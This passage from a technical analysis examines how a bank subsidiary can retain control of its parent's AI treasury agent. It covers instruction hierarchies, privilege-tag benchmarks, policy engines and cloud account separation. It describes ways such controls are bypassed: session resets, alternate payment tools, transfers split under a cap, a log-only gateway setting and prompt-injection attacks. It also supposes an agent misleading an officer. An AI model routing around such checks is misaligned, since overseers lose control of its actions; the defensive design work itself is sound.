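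The SEC expected the average broker to spend about $51,000 on technology for such checks at the start and $47,300 a year afterwards, assuming 95% of firms would only have to upgrade an existing system. It estimated that a firm starting from nothing would need $102,500 of hardware and software and 720 hours of work. These figures are from 2010 and concern trading systems, so they are only a rough guide to a bank's costs, which could be quite different. The SEC also accepted that the rule might cause some smaller brokers to merge.

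### When the parent wants a tighter limit

Exclusive control, read literally, would prevent a parent from changing its subsidiary's limits, even to make them stricter. Suppose the invented bank can send group companies up to £5m a day without an officer's approval. The parent discovers a fraud elsewhere in the group and wants to cut that limit to £2m. If it has to wait for the bank to act, the money is at risk for longer.

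The brokerage company ConvergEx raised this problem when the SEC consulted on the rule. It argued that customers should be free to tighten the controls, provided that the broker set and enforced the basic limits. The SEC kept its wording but confirmed that a customer may have stricter controls of its own. The broker cannot rely on them in place of its own checks.

The same arrangement would let either the bank or its parent tighten a limit without loosening the other's. Each would have a separate limit, and a payment would have to satisfy both:

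- Effective cap = the lower of the bank's cap and the parent's cap.
- Effective floor = the higher of the bank's floor and the parent's floor.

With the parent's cap at £2m and the bank's at £5m, the agent can send up to £2m without approval. If the parent later raises its cap to £50m, the effective cap returns only to £5m. The parent's original instruction uses £380m as the floor, but the bank's higher floor of £400m applies. The agent can therefore send at most £420m − £400m = £20m that evening, and anything above the cap still needs a bank officer's approval.

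Stock exchanges already offer similar functions. According to a guide from the exchange operator MIAX (2023), if a member sets two maximum order sizes that apply to the same order, the lower one prevails. A proposal published by Justia (2020) would let a trading firm and its clearing firm, which bears the risk of the trades, set different thresholds if the trading firm agrees. NYSE offers its risk controls to clearing firms on the same condition.

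An exclusive power to loosen limits still allows the parent to add stricter ones, whereas an exclusive power to change them prevents anyone else from altering them in either direction. For numerical limits, the exclusive power to loosen is the one the subsidiary needs. The two companies' limits should be in separate settings, however, because an administrator who can enter £2m in a shared setting can usually enter £50m.

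Tightening limits can also do harm. A customer that blocks its own orders costs its broker some commission, but a parent that set a cap of zero on all the bank's payments could stop depositors from withdrawing their money. The group could exempt the bank's legally required payments from the parent's limits. It could also have the parent's emergency limits expire after a few hours unless a bank officer confirms them.

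### When the parent must fix a security flaw

Many changes are not clearly tighter or looser. Suppose the parent finds a flaw in the agent's connecting software that would let an attacker take over the agent, and it has a patch ready. The patch might also alter how the software counts payments or which account it uses, so someone has to test the new version to know whether it is stricter than the old one. The same is true of a new model or data source. For these changes the subsidiary needs the exclusive power to change, which in practice means that nothing takes effect without its approval.

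The SEC's rule lets an independent supplier install upgrades to a broker's checks if the broker examines the upgrades. The supplier may also adjust the settings on the broker's behalf, but only at the broker's specific direction each time, not under a standing instruction. A bank could apply the same standard to patches to the agent. Its officer could tell the parent to install a particular patch, but could not approve all future patches in advance.

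While the bank examines the patch, the parent can protect the agent by immediately switching off the faulty tool or the whole agent, since this only tightens the restrictions on it. The parent can then install the patch once the bank has approved it under an emergency procedure. For the treasury agent, this would mean that staff move cash by hand for an evening. An agent that screens payments for fraud is a harder case, because switching it off may do more damage than installing a patch that nobody at the bank has examined. It would be reasonable to let the parent install such a patch immediately if the bank's own limits are in separate software and the bank can reverse the change. This would be an exception to exclusive control, so the bank should agree to it in advance and keep it narrow.

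The exception should not cover the software that enforces the bank's limits. Anyone who can replace that software can also remove the £400m floor, so if the flaw is there, the bank should install the patch itself or direct an independent supplier to do so.

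## Ranking the subsidiary's policy above the parent's prompt inside the model

The cheapest way to give the invented bank's rules some influence over the agent is to add them to the model's prompt, next to the parent's instructions. This requires no new software or separate cloud account. But the model then has one instruction to keep £380m in the bank and another to keep £400m, and the size of the evening payment depends on which one it follows.

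Model developers train their models to settle such conflicts by source. An application sends the model messages, each labelled with a role such as developer, user or tool. Training includes examples in which messages with different labels conflict, and the model learns to follow the one with the higher-ranking label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, trace this method, the instruction hierarchy, to a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues. They also point out that training fixes the labels, usually at fewer than five levels, and that all instructions under one label count as equal, a limitation that matters for corporate groups.

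A model that has learned to prefer developer messages will also occasionally fail to follow that ranking, whereas a payment system that compares two numbers gives the same result every time.

### The level at which both companies write

OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the change log lists an update to the chain of command, as OpenAI calls the ranking. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, defines five levels:

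| Level | Who writes at this level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages that it inserts | OpenAI |
| Developer | The customer that builds an application on the model | OpenAI |
| User | The person or program that uses the application | OpenAI and the developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | Developers and users, even by implication |

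The Model Spec also contains some default instructions at the developer and user levels. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults should leave users and developers as much freedom as safety allows.

A company that deploys an agent writes its instructions at the developer level. OpenAI defines a developer as a customer of its API, and in a corporate group that customer is normally the parent. The parent may give the bank its own passage in the developer message, but there is no level for a subsidiary that should outrank the developer.

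The model therefore has no built-in rule that favours the bank, and the bank's licence does not affect which instruction it follows. If the two companies' instructions arrive in separate developer messages, the later message supersedes the earlier one. The agent should then send £40m if the parent's message comes last and respect the £400m floor if the bank's does. If both instructions are in one message, there is no later message to follow, and the model has to infer from the wording what the developer wants.

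The higher levels help the bank only a little. Root rules forbid the model to break the law, and thezvi notes that the new version puts more emphasis on this. The bank chose the £400m floor itself, but if it were a legal minimum and the prompt included that fact, the model might refuse the transfer whatever the parent wrote. The Model Spec also instructs the model to control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which might lead it to warn that the bank's reserves were falling. But the new version places this principle at the user level, where a developer can explicitly override it.

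The system level would suit the bank much better because developers cannot override it. However, only OpenAI can write instructions at that level, and no model provider seems to offer to rank a subsidiary's limits above its parent's instructions.

Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, is less strict. thezvi contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The version published in January 2026 gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the companies that deploy Claude) and then to users, but not as a strict hierarchy. The parent and the bank would both count as operators, so this order does not rank one above the other either. One tie-breaker might help the bank: if an operator's instructions conflict, Claude should lean towards the more cautious one. Keeping £20m more in the bank looks like the cautious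 choice, although a parent short of cash might disagree.

A capable model may do better than these formal rules suggest. According to thezvi, under the new Model Spec the model should follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter, and check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection. An agent whose prompt contained both £380m and £400m might well stop and ask, but it might ask the parent's treasury team rather than the subsidiary. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated document.

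### A precedence clause in one prompt

The group could add a sentence to the operator prompt saying that the bank's rules prevail over everything else in it. The parent's team would keep its own instructions, list the bank's two rules under a separate heading and put the clause at the top. If the bank has made no other payments to group companies that day, the evening should go like this:

1. The model works out the £40m transfer from the parent's instruction, as before.
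2. It compares this with the bank's rules. The floor allows £20m, and the daily limit allows £5m without an officer's approval.
3. Following the clause, it sends £5m and asks a bank officer to approve the other £15m.

The clause works because the parent, as the developer, has itself told the model which rules to follow. It takes almost no work to add and does not depend on any one provider's authority levels.

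Its weakness is that it has no more authority than the text around it, so a later developer message can cancel it. thezvi discusses a similar case, in which a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a cake, the model should check before ordering it, unless the user expressly sets the earlier rule aside. thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly than this.

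The bank also needs a rule that is harder to override, and that rule has to bind another company. If the same approach applies to developers, the clause would protect the floor from a treasury employee who had forgotten about it, but not from one who wrote that the agent should leave only £380m tonight despite the bank's rules.

### Moving the parent's text to a lower level

The bank's policy takes precedence over the parent's instruction if the policy is in the developer message and the instruction arrives as a user message. A request to send everything above £380m then conflicts with a higher-level instruction, so the model complies only as far as the bank's rules allow. The payment is again £5m, with £15m awaiting approval. The order of the messages no longer matters, and the parent cannot expressly set the floor aside, because a user message does not override a developer message. This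 remedy is also probably more dependable than a clause, because it uses labels that the model learned in training.

The bank could restrict the parent further by delivering the parent's instruction as a tool result, for example an entry in a list of treasury requests. The instruction would then have no authority of its own. In its developer message, the bank could tell the model to carry out any listed transfer within the bank's limits, so the parent would have only the authority that the bank had delegated.

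The same rule can work against the bank. If the parent's software fetches the bank's policy from a document store whenever the agent starts work, the policy arrives as a tool result. The model should treat it as information, not as an instruction, unless the developer message gives it authority. A bank that has seen its policy in the document store could easily assume that the policy binds the agent.

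Giving the parent's text a lower priority also takes work. An operator prompt contains far more than one treasury instruction, and may explain which tools to use, how to fill in a payment order and when to stop. If all of this moves to the user level, the bank's employees, who also write user messages, may overrule parts of it by accident. If some of it stays at the developer level, someone has to separate the technical instructions from the parent's business decisions, and repeat this after each revision.

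A ranking also does not help where the bank's policy has a gap, because it only settles conflicts. If the policy covers cash transfers but omits pledging the bank's bonds as security for the parent's debts, an instruction to pledge them does not conflict with the policy, and the model will probably follow it.

### Explicit privilege tags

Zhang and colleagues propose ranking individual instructions instead of whole messages. The software that assembles the prompt puts a pair of markers around each instruction, with a number for its rank. The prompt starts with a direction to follow as many instructions as possible and, in a conflict, to follow the one with the lower number. If the numbers are equal, the later instruction takes priority. In a second version, the numbers are scores and the highest takes priority, which makes it easier to insert a new rank between two existing ones.

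The tags work within a message label, so they suit two companies that share one developer message. The bank's floor and daily limit could have rank 1 and the parent's treasury instruction rank 2. If the model applies the tags correctly, it sends £5m and asks for approval to send the rest, as before.

Tags also allow a finer division of authority than the other two remedies, because neither company has to outrank the other on every subject. For example, the group could rank the parent's anti-money-laundering rules above the bank's commercial preferences, and the bank's liquidity floor above the parent's treasury instructions. The drawback is that the model has to apply a ranking that first appears in the prompt.

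### How well models follow the tags

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 853 tasks. In 427 of them, a model writes a short Python program while following 12 style instructions, some of which conflict. For example, one instruction may specify indents of two spaces and another indents of four. The other 426 tasks use prompts from 46 real-world agents, to which the researchers added conflicting instructions written by a language model. The coding tasks have up to 12 ranks and the agent tasks up to seven, and the researchers assigned the ranks at random. A model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction and, in the coding tasks, its program works.

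The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. Human checks of the benchmark suggested that a score of about 80% was possible, so flawed tasks do not explain most of the failures.

The coding tasks came in three versions with the same number of winning instructions: six ranks with no conflicts, eight ranks with four conflicts, and 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts. From the first version to the last, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Because ranks and conflicts increased together, the test cannot show which caused the fall.

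The format of the tags also mattered. When scores replaced ranks, without changing which instruction should win, GPT-5.4 did 8.4 points worse on the coding tasks and Opus 4.6 did 8.0 points worse. Some other models improved, one by 5.9 points. Changing the scores by up to three in either direction, while keeping their order, reversed the result on at least 8% of the tasks for five of the six models in this test, though some reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. A bank that relied on tags would have to treat a change of notation as a change to the control and retest it.

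The amount of reasoning a model does before answering had a larger effect. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning switched off and 60.9% at the high setting. In the invented group, the parent chooses that setting and may prefer a lower one, because more reasoning usually costs more.

### Why 40% is not the bank's failure rate

A model can score low on this benchmark and still follow any one instruction fairly reliably. The tasks based on real agents have an average of 12.8 winning instructions, and the model must satisfy all of them to pass. If a model followed each of 13 instructions with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would pass 0.95¹³ ≈ 51% of such tasks. Some failures probably also concern instructions that nothing contradicted. The bank's problem involves only two ranks and two rules, so these scores do not mean that the agent would ignore the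 bank's floor on three evenings out of five.

Random ranks also make the tasks harder because an instruction's content gives no clue to its importance, whereas a bank's liquidity floor looks like a rule that should restrict a transfer. The results can't be extended to two ranks either, because even the easiest version of the coding tasks had six ranks, and it had no conflicts.

Models do much better on tests with two levels. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report on GPT-5, in which the model scores above 99% on tests such as keeping its system prompt confidential when a user asks for it. These tests use the labels the model learned in training, so they are most relevant to the remedy of moving the parent's text to the user level. But keeping a prompt confidential is a different task from reducing a payment. No published test seems to set a parent's instruction against its subsidiary's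 within one developer message. There also seem to be no results on the Many-Tier benchmark for models released since the paper appeared in April 2026.

Even 99% might be too low for the bank, because the same conflict arises every evening. A 1% error rate over 250 working days means two or three expected failures a year, any of which could take the bank below its floor. But the errors may not be independent, because the agent receives nearly the same text each evening. It might make no errors all year, or fail every evening for a week.

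The bank could measure the rate by running the real prompt many times with dummy accounts and varied balances. If 3,000 independent runs produced no breach, the bank could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%, which would mean at most one failure every four years or so on average. The result would hold only for that model, prompt and reasoning setting, and only if the test balances resembled the real ones.

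### Who assembles the prompt

All three remedies depend on the bank's text reaching the model in the right place. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trusted party assigns the ranks, for example through software that follows the application developer's rules. In the invented group, the parent is the application developer.

OpenAI lets a developer send any sequence of developer and user messages. The parent's software assembles that sequence each time it calls the model, and the model cannot tell which company wrote a passage or whether one is missing. A small change by the parent is enough to undo any of the remedies:

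| Remedy | Payment if the model follows the ranking | Change that restores the £40m payment |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence clause | £5m, with £15m awaiting approval | The parent leaves out the clause and the bank's rules |
| Parent's text at a lower level | The same | The parent puts its instruction in a developer message after the bank's |
| Privilege tags | The same | The parent gives its own instruction the better rank |

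The parent may do this without meaning to. An agent that works for a long time can accumulate more text than the model can process, so its software has to drop some. OpenAI says that ChatGPT favours the newest and most relevant material when it shortens long conversations. If the parent's software worked similarly, it might drop the bank's policy, which would be among the oldest text. An employee could also restore an old version of the prompt that contained a lower floor.

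Ranking therefore fails the control test if the parent assembles the prompt. The bank can write limits, but it cannot ensure that the model receives them. It can see its own passage but not the complete text, and the parent can change either without the bank's approval. The bank would need the parent's records to prove to its supervisor that the policy was in the prompt on a given evening. Ranking also gives the bank no way to stop the agent.

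The bank does better if it assembles the prompt itself. The parent would send its instructions as plain text, and software that the bank administers would add the bank's policy, apply the labels or tags and pass everything to the model. The bank could then read the complete prompt, refuse the parent's edits and keep a copy for its supervisor. If the bank lacked the staff, an independent supplier could do this at its direction, much as the SEC allows for brokers' risk checks. The parent must not hold a credential that the bank's payment system accepts, because it could then run a second copy of the agent with its own prompt.

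A complete copy of the prompt proves only what the model received, and the model may still get the payment wrong. For the £400m floor and the £5m limit, the bank would do better to rely on separate software that refuses any payment that breaches either one. Ranking is more useful for rules that are hard to express in software, such as an insurer's duty to treat claimants fairly. It also leaves the software with fewer payments to refuse, since an agent given the bank's limits will usually request no more than £5m.

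## Enforcing the subsidiary's policy outside the model

A policy engine is ordinary software, separate from the model, that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. If the invented bank puts its floor in a policy engine, the floor still applies even if the parent leaves the bank's policy out of the prompt or the model ranks the two companies' instructions wrongly. The agent can request any payment, but a payment goes through only if the engine allows it.

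AWS sells a policy engine as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to 3 March 2026 and explains that the rules sit outside the agent's code, so a compliance team can change them without touching the agent. At the bank, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a payment of £40m to the parent.
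2. The call arrives at a gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools.
3. The gateway passes the call to the engine, which compares the caller, the tool and the amount with the rules.
4. If the rules allow the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment system. Otherwise the payment system never receives it.

Customers at first wrote the rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, they now use Dogwood, an extension of Cedar in which existing Cedar rules still work.

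### Combining the rules of two companies

If both the bank and its parent have rules for the agent, a call should go ahead only if both permit it and neither forbids it. For numerical limits, this gives the same result as taking the lower cap and the higher floor.

Cedar does only part of this. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the engine allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. A prohibition from either company therefore always blocks the call, but if there is no prohibition, permission from either company is enough. Suppose the bank permits transfers of up to £5m, and the parent adds a rule to the same engine that permits transfers of any size. The £40m transfer then passes. The bank has to write its limits as prohibitions, for example "forbid any transfer that would leave less than £400m". Alternatively, the group could keep each company's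 rules in a separate engine and send every call through both.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, deliberately lets an agent do anything that any one of its policies allows. Each policy grants one specific ability, such as paying a particular vendor up to a set amount. This is convenient when one owner writes all the policies, but with two owners, the looser policy would prevail.

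*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published design to what a subsidiary needs. The owner of a data source writes a policy that limits what any agent may do there. An agent's builder can add a second policy, which can only narrow the first. If the bank owns the data source and the parent builds the agent, the parent can forbid transfers that the bank would allow, but it cannot permit any that the bank has not allowed.

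Refusing calls by default also blocks actions that ranking instructions inside the model can allow. If the parent prompts the agent to pledge the bank's bonds and the bank's policy doesn't cover bonds, the engine refuses the call because no rule permits it.

The companies will also want to change their rules, but only the bank should be able to loosen its own. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) shows how software can tell whether a change loosens the rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, checks whether the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules would allow. If so, the change only narrows the agent's powers and takes effect automatically. If not, someone has to approve it. With this check, the parent could cut a £5m cap to £2m at once, but raising it to £50m would need a bank officer's approval.

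### Resolving the £40m transfer

The bank's two rules and the parent's rules fit in a few lines of pseudocode, with amounts in millions of pounds:

```
request: pay AMOUNT to a group company

lock the bank's payment record
  cash = liquid assets - payments accepted but not yet settled
  sent = payments to group companies accepted today

  if either company forbids the payment            -> REFUSE
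  if either company has no rule permitting it      -> REFUSE
  if cash - AMOUNT < 400                           -> REFUSE
  if sent + AMOUNT > 5 and no officer has approved -> HOLD
  otherwise add AMOUNT to the record               -> PAY
unlock
```

The agent first asks to send £40m. This would leave £380m of the £420m, which is below the £400m floor, so the engine refuses. The floor allows at most £20m. If the agent asks for that amount, the request exceeds the £5m daily limit, so the engine holds it for an officer. If the agent asks for £5m, the engine pays.

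After that payment the bank has £415m, and the agent can request another £15m. That would leave £400m, which the floor allows, but it would bring the day's total to £20m, so a bank officer has to approve it ("Refusing single actions and shutting the agent down" describes this step). The other £20m that the parent wanted cannot leave the bank that evening, even with an officer's approval.

The engine refuses the £40m payment outright instead of cutting it to £5m. Millstone and colleagues describe a function that lowers a number in a request to the permitted maximum, but refusal seems safer for payments. A partial payment may be wrong for reasons the rule does not cover, such as an invoice that must be paid in full.

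The agent may then need help making an acceptable request. The engine in *Sapien* (2026), another research system, adds its rules to the agent's context so the agent can plan around them. Millstone and colleagues' system returns only an unexplained failure, which reveals less to an attacker. The parent already knows about the bank's £400m floor, so the bank has little reason to hide it from the parent's agent and could explain each refusal.

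### Why the bank needs a running total

A simpler rule would forbid any single transfer above £5m, but the agent could still send £40m in eight transfers of £5m. Even an agent with no malicious intent may well try smaller amounts if it is told to move £40m and the transfer is refused.

The floor helps only if the engine uses a current balance. If it uses that morning's balance, each of the eight checks compares £415m (£420m − £5m) with the £400m floor, and all eight transfers pass.

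| Rules applied to eight transfers of £5m | Transfers that pass without approval | Liquid assets afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per transfer | 8 | £380m |
| Limit per transfer, and a floor checked against the morning's balance | 8 | £380m |
| Limit per transfer, and a floor checked against the current balance | 4 | £400m |
| Daily total, and a floor checked against the current balance | 1 | £415m |

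Even with a current balance, a limit on each transfer allows £20m in transfers without an officer's approval, four times what the bank's policy permits. Enforcing that policy requires a limit on the daily total.

Plain Cedar cannot keep a total, because it evaluates each request separately. Dogwood adds rules that can depend on earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up the transfers of the last five minutes and forbids any that would bring the total to 3,000. The bank could adapt it by setting the window to 24 hours, the longest that AWS's *Temporal policies* allows. It would also have to change the rule to forbid only totals above £5m, because forbidding a total of exactly £5m would block the first permitted payment. A 24-hour window is slightly stricter than a daily limit, since a payment at 6.05pm on Monday would still count at 6pm on Tuesday.

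Such a rule can fail when requests arrive together. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) relays an AWS example in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has settled. A rule that adds up completed transfers computes a total of zero each time and allows all three, despite a cap of $5,000. Adding up requests instead would block the third. The pseudocode avoids this because it locks the record and counts each payment as soon as the engine accepts it.

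A more serious weakness for a corporate group is that AgentCore counts only within a session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session. At the bank, the caller is the parent's software. If it opened a new session for each £5m transfer, every transfer would count as the first, and the daily limit would block none of the eight. The count can also reset unintentionally, because adding or updating one of these rules ends open sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history.

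The bank should therefore keep the total in its own payment system, which records every payment to a group company, whichever agent, session or employee started it. The engine could consult that record, or the payment system could apply the daily limit itself. A limit in the payment system would also cover a second agent if the parent deployed one later.

### How engines perform in tests

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda compared agents that had only written rules in their prompts with agents that also had an engine. The agents worked with imitations of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow, and many of the tasks involved something the policy restricted. Adding rules to the prompt reduced the share of trials in which the agent made a forbidden change from 8.1% to 5.5%, and adding the engine reduced it to zero. On a broader measure that also counts protected data reaching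 the model or the final answer, failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2%.

The agents also completed 60.9% of the tasks, down from 79.1%. Part of this drop was intended, because the policy prohibited some of the tasks. Only five of the 71 tasks needed no intervention, so the test is weak evidence of how often an engine would obstruct ordinary work.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested an engine on simulated bank accounts, using AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in data that the agent reads. They compared their own system, which draws its rules from a written policy, with *Progent*, which has a language model write rules for each request:

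| Source of the rules | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No engine | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| The user's request | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| The written policy | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Shi and colleagues report better results for *Progent*, with attack success falling from 39.9% to 1.0% across all of AgentDojo. Yu and colleagues used a different model and only the 16 banking tasks. With so few tasks, the difference between the two engines on ordinary tasks could be chance. Yu and colleagues' explanation of the attacks that got past *Progent* is more useful than the exact rates. In most of these attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, so rules based on the request could not restrict where the money went. A standing policy of paying only recipients the user had named or paid before stopped every payment to the attacker.

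The source of the rules matters even more for the bank, because the request comes from the parent. If software derived the rules from a request for £40m, they would permit £40m. The bank has to check amounts as well as recipients. In 8 of 288 trials of Yu and colleagues' engine, the agent sent an attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed, and the bank has certainly paid its parent before.

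Translating a written policy into rules introduces errors. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to write the first draft of the rules, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools needed to authenticate the user. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for a simulated airline and 13% for a simulated retailer. The final rules cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline's agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer's. An engine applies its rules exactly, so the remaining violations presumably come from policy clauses that the rules did not fully capture.

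AWS also offers to convert plain language into rules, but the conversion could easily go wrong. "Liquid assets must never fall below £400m" might become a rule that forbids transfers while liquid assets are below £400m. That rule would check the £420m balance before the payment and allow the £40m transfer, leaving the bank with £380m. Checks for technical faults would miss the mistake because the rule is well formed.

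Yu and colleagues also ran their rules over records of past work and found one that refused 95.9% of the calls in successful tasks. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a similar check for live traffic in AgentCore, which records the calls a rule would have refused without refusing them. Both methods mostly reveal rules that are too strict. To find rules that are too loose, the bank needs test payments that should be refused, such as one that would leave £399m.

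### Duties, judgement and text

Two sets of prohibitions can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies both. The engine can therefore always apply the stricter rule. But a duty can conflict with a prohibition. For example, the bank might have to report to its supervisor on the day its liquid assets fall below £400m, while the parent forbids the agent to send financial data outside the group. If the engine always enforces prohibitions, it blocks the report and the bank breaks its duty.

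The bank should exempt required reports from the parent's rules, but the exemption only allows the agent to file a report. An engine can refuse a call the agent proposes but cannot make the agent propose one. According to InfoQ, rules about what must eventually happen are on Dogwood's roadmap. Until Dogwood supports such rules, the bank could use a timer in its own systems that alerts an officer if nobody has filed the report by the afternoon. If a law in the parent's country forbids the disclosure, the two companies have a legal conflict that software cannot resolve.

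Some rules need judgement, such as an insurer's duty to treat claimants fairly. *ActGov* (2026), a research system, uses the language model only to label the facts of a case and leaves the decision to fixed rules. An insurer might have a model label whether a claimant's letter mentions a serious illness, and a rule could then send every refusal of such a claim to a member of staff. AWS has taken a similar approach since June 2026, when its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that rules can use the results of its checks for harmful content and personal information. For example, a rule can refuse a call that a check scores above 0.7.

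These methods make the decision predictable once the label exists, but the label can still be wrong. The subsidiary should choose and test the model that does the labelling, because a parent that controlled that model could change the outcome without changing the rules. In the insurer's example, a person still makes most of the judgement. Fairness involves more than a few labels can capture, and a rule written to decide every claim would probably be crude or very long.

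An engine also misses harm that an agent does through text alone. Millstone and colleagues found that four of 1,065 answers contained a protected email address that their system had removed from the data. The agents had worked it out from a person's name and the usual form of the company's addresses. At the bank, the agent might tell an officer that the parent will return the £15m in the morning, though nobody has agreed to that, and the officer might approve the transfer as a result. No tool call is involved until the approval, and the parent's content filters would probably not block the claim because its wording is innocuous.

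The bank can apply its rules to some of this text by requiring the agent to send every message through a tool call that passes through the gateway. The bank should also give the officer figures from its own ledger alongside the agent's explanation.

### Other routes and false data

Rules at a gateway apply only to calls that pass through it. Suppose the parent has given the agent a second tool, for settling invoices within the group, that connects directly to the payment system. The agent could send the £40m as an invoice payment, and the engine would have no record of it. The agent might do this without intending to evade the rules, just because the first tool had failed.

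Making the payment system accept only the gateway's credential would protect the bank better than searching for every such tool, because the search would be laborious and the parent could add another tool the next day. Millstone and colleagues keep the credential for the underlying system behind their engine, where the agent cannot obtain it. If the parent's agent tried another route, the payment system would reject the request. The bank's employees would need separate credentials for payments they make by hand.

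The engine can also apply a correct rule to false data. To check the floor, it needs to know the bank's liquid assets, and it must not take the figure from the agent, which may have misread or invented it. Yu and colleagues' engine relies on what tools return and what users write, never on what the model generates. That is not enough if the parent supplies the software that fetches the balance. If the software overstated the balance by £20m, the evening transfer would pass the floor, because £440m − £40m = £400m. This could happen innocently, for instance if the software counted a deposit that the parent had promised but not yet made.

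To enforce the daily limit, the engine also needs a list of the companies in the group. If the parent maintains that list, a newly created subsidiary might be missing from it, and the agent could then pay that company as if it were an outsider. The bank should therefore maintain the list itself and read the balance from its own ledger at the moment of the decision. It should also record the time of each payment itself, since a wrong date would put the payment in the wrong day's total.

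### Who must own the parts

A bank that writes its own rules can still lose control of them if the parent holds one of the other parts:

| Part | Who should hold it | What the parent could do if it held the part |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's rules | The bank | Delete or loosen the £400m floor |
| The engine | The bank, or an independent supplier under its direction | Replace the engine or delete it with its rules |
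| The gateway | The bank | Stop enforcing the engine's decisions |
| The credential for the payment system | The bank, for use by its gateway | Pay without using the gateway |
| The balance and the list of group companies | The bank | Overstate the balance or leave a company off the list |

The gateway is probably the easiest of these to overlook. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* shows that in AgentCore, the gateway's settings specify a policy engine and whether the gateway enforces that engine's decisions or only logs them. If it only logs them, the rules can't block anything. An employee of the parent who changed that one setting could let the £40m through while every rule in the bank's engine remained in place and marked as active. The same employee could also detach the engine.

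AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* lists the permissions that allow such changes, including those to update a gateway and to update or delete a policy. The parent's staff should have none of these permissions for the bank's gateway and engine. If the parent wants its own rules, it can run them in an engine it controls or send its proposed prohibitions to the bank. The bank's ownership is also incomplete while the parent is the root administrator of the bank's cloud account. "Separate cloud accounts and credentials" covers this problem.

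The bank can do all of this without running the agent. Classmethod's *[Quick Tip] Cross-Account Access to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway with IAM Authentication* explains how an agent in one AWS account can call a gateway in another, if the gateway's owner allows it. The parent could keep its treasury agent in its own account, and the bank would control the gateway and everything behind it.

With that division, the bank passes most of the control test for payments. It can set limits the parent cannot loosen, and it can stop every tool call through the gateway with a single prohibition, which AgentCore applies within a few seconds. It can also see each call the agent proposes, including those the engine refuses, and keep its own record of them for the supervisor. But it cannot see the agent's prompt or model version, or approve changes to them. That gap is tolerable for the treasury agent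 but not for an insurer's claims agent, because a small change to the prompt could make the claims agent harsher on claimants even if every tool call still complied with the rules.

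## Separate cloud accounts and credentials

The bank's gateway and policy engine run in a cloud account, and whoever administers that account can change them. If the account is part of the parent's account structure, one of the parent's cloud engineers could access it and stop the gateway from enforcing the bank's rules. How easily depends on how far the group has separated the two companies' accounts.

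### Three degrees of separation

The weakest separation is a labelled space inside the parent's own account, where the parent's engineers tag certain resources as the bank's and give the bank's staff permission to use them. AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* describes an account as a natural boundary for security, access and billing. A tag creates no such boundary, so the account's administrators can read, change or delete the tagged resources and withdraw the bank's access.

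A member account has a boundary of its own, but the parent can still cross it. AWS lets a customer join several accounts into what it calls an organisation, which the customer runs from one management account. If the parent holds the management account, it is the root administrator and has several ways to overrule the bank:

- When the parent creates an account for the bank in the console, AWS automatically adds a role with full administrative permissions, which the parent's staff can use from the management account.
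- If the parent turns on central root access, its staff can create or delete the account's root password, as AWS explains, and open short sessions with root powers for particular tasks.
- The parent can write policies that cap what people in the account may do, including the bank's own administrators.

A bank that joins with an existing account is slightly better off, because AWS does not automatically add the administrator role to that account. But the parent could still open a root session or write a policy that prevents the bank's administrators from changing the gateway.

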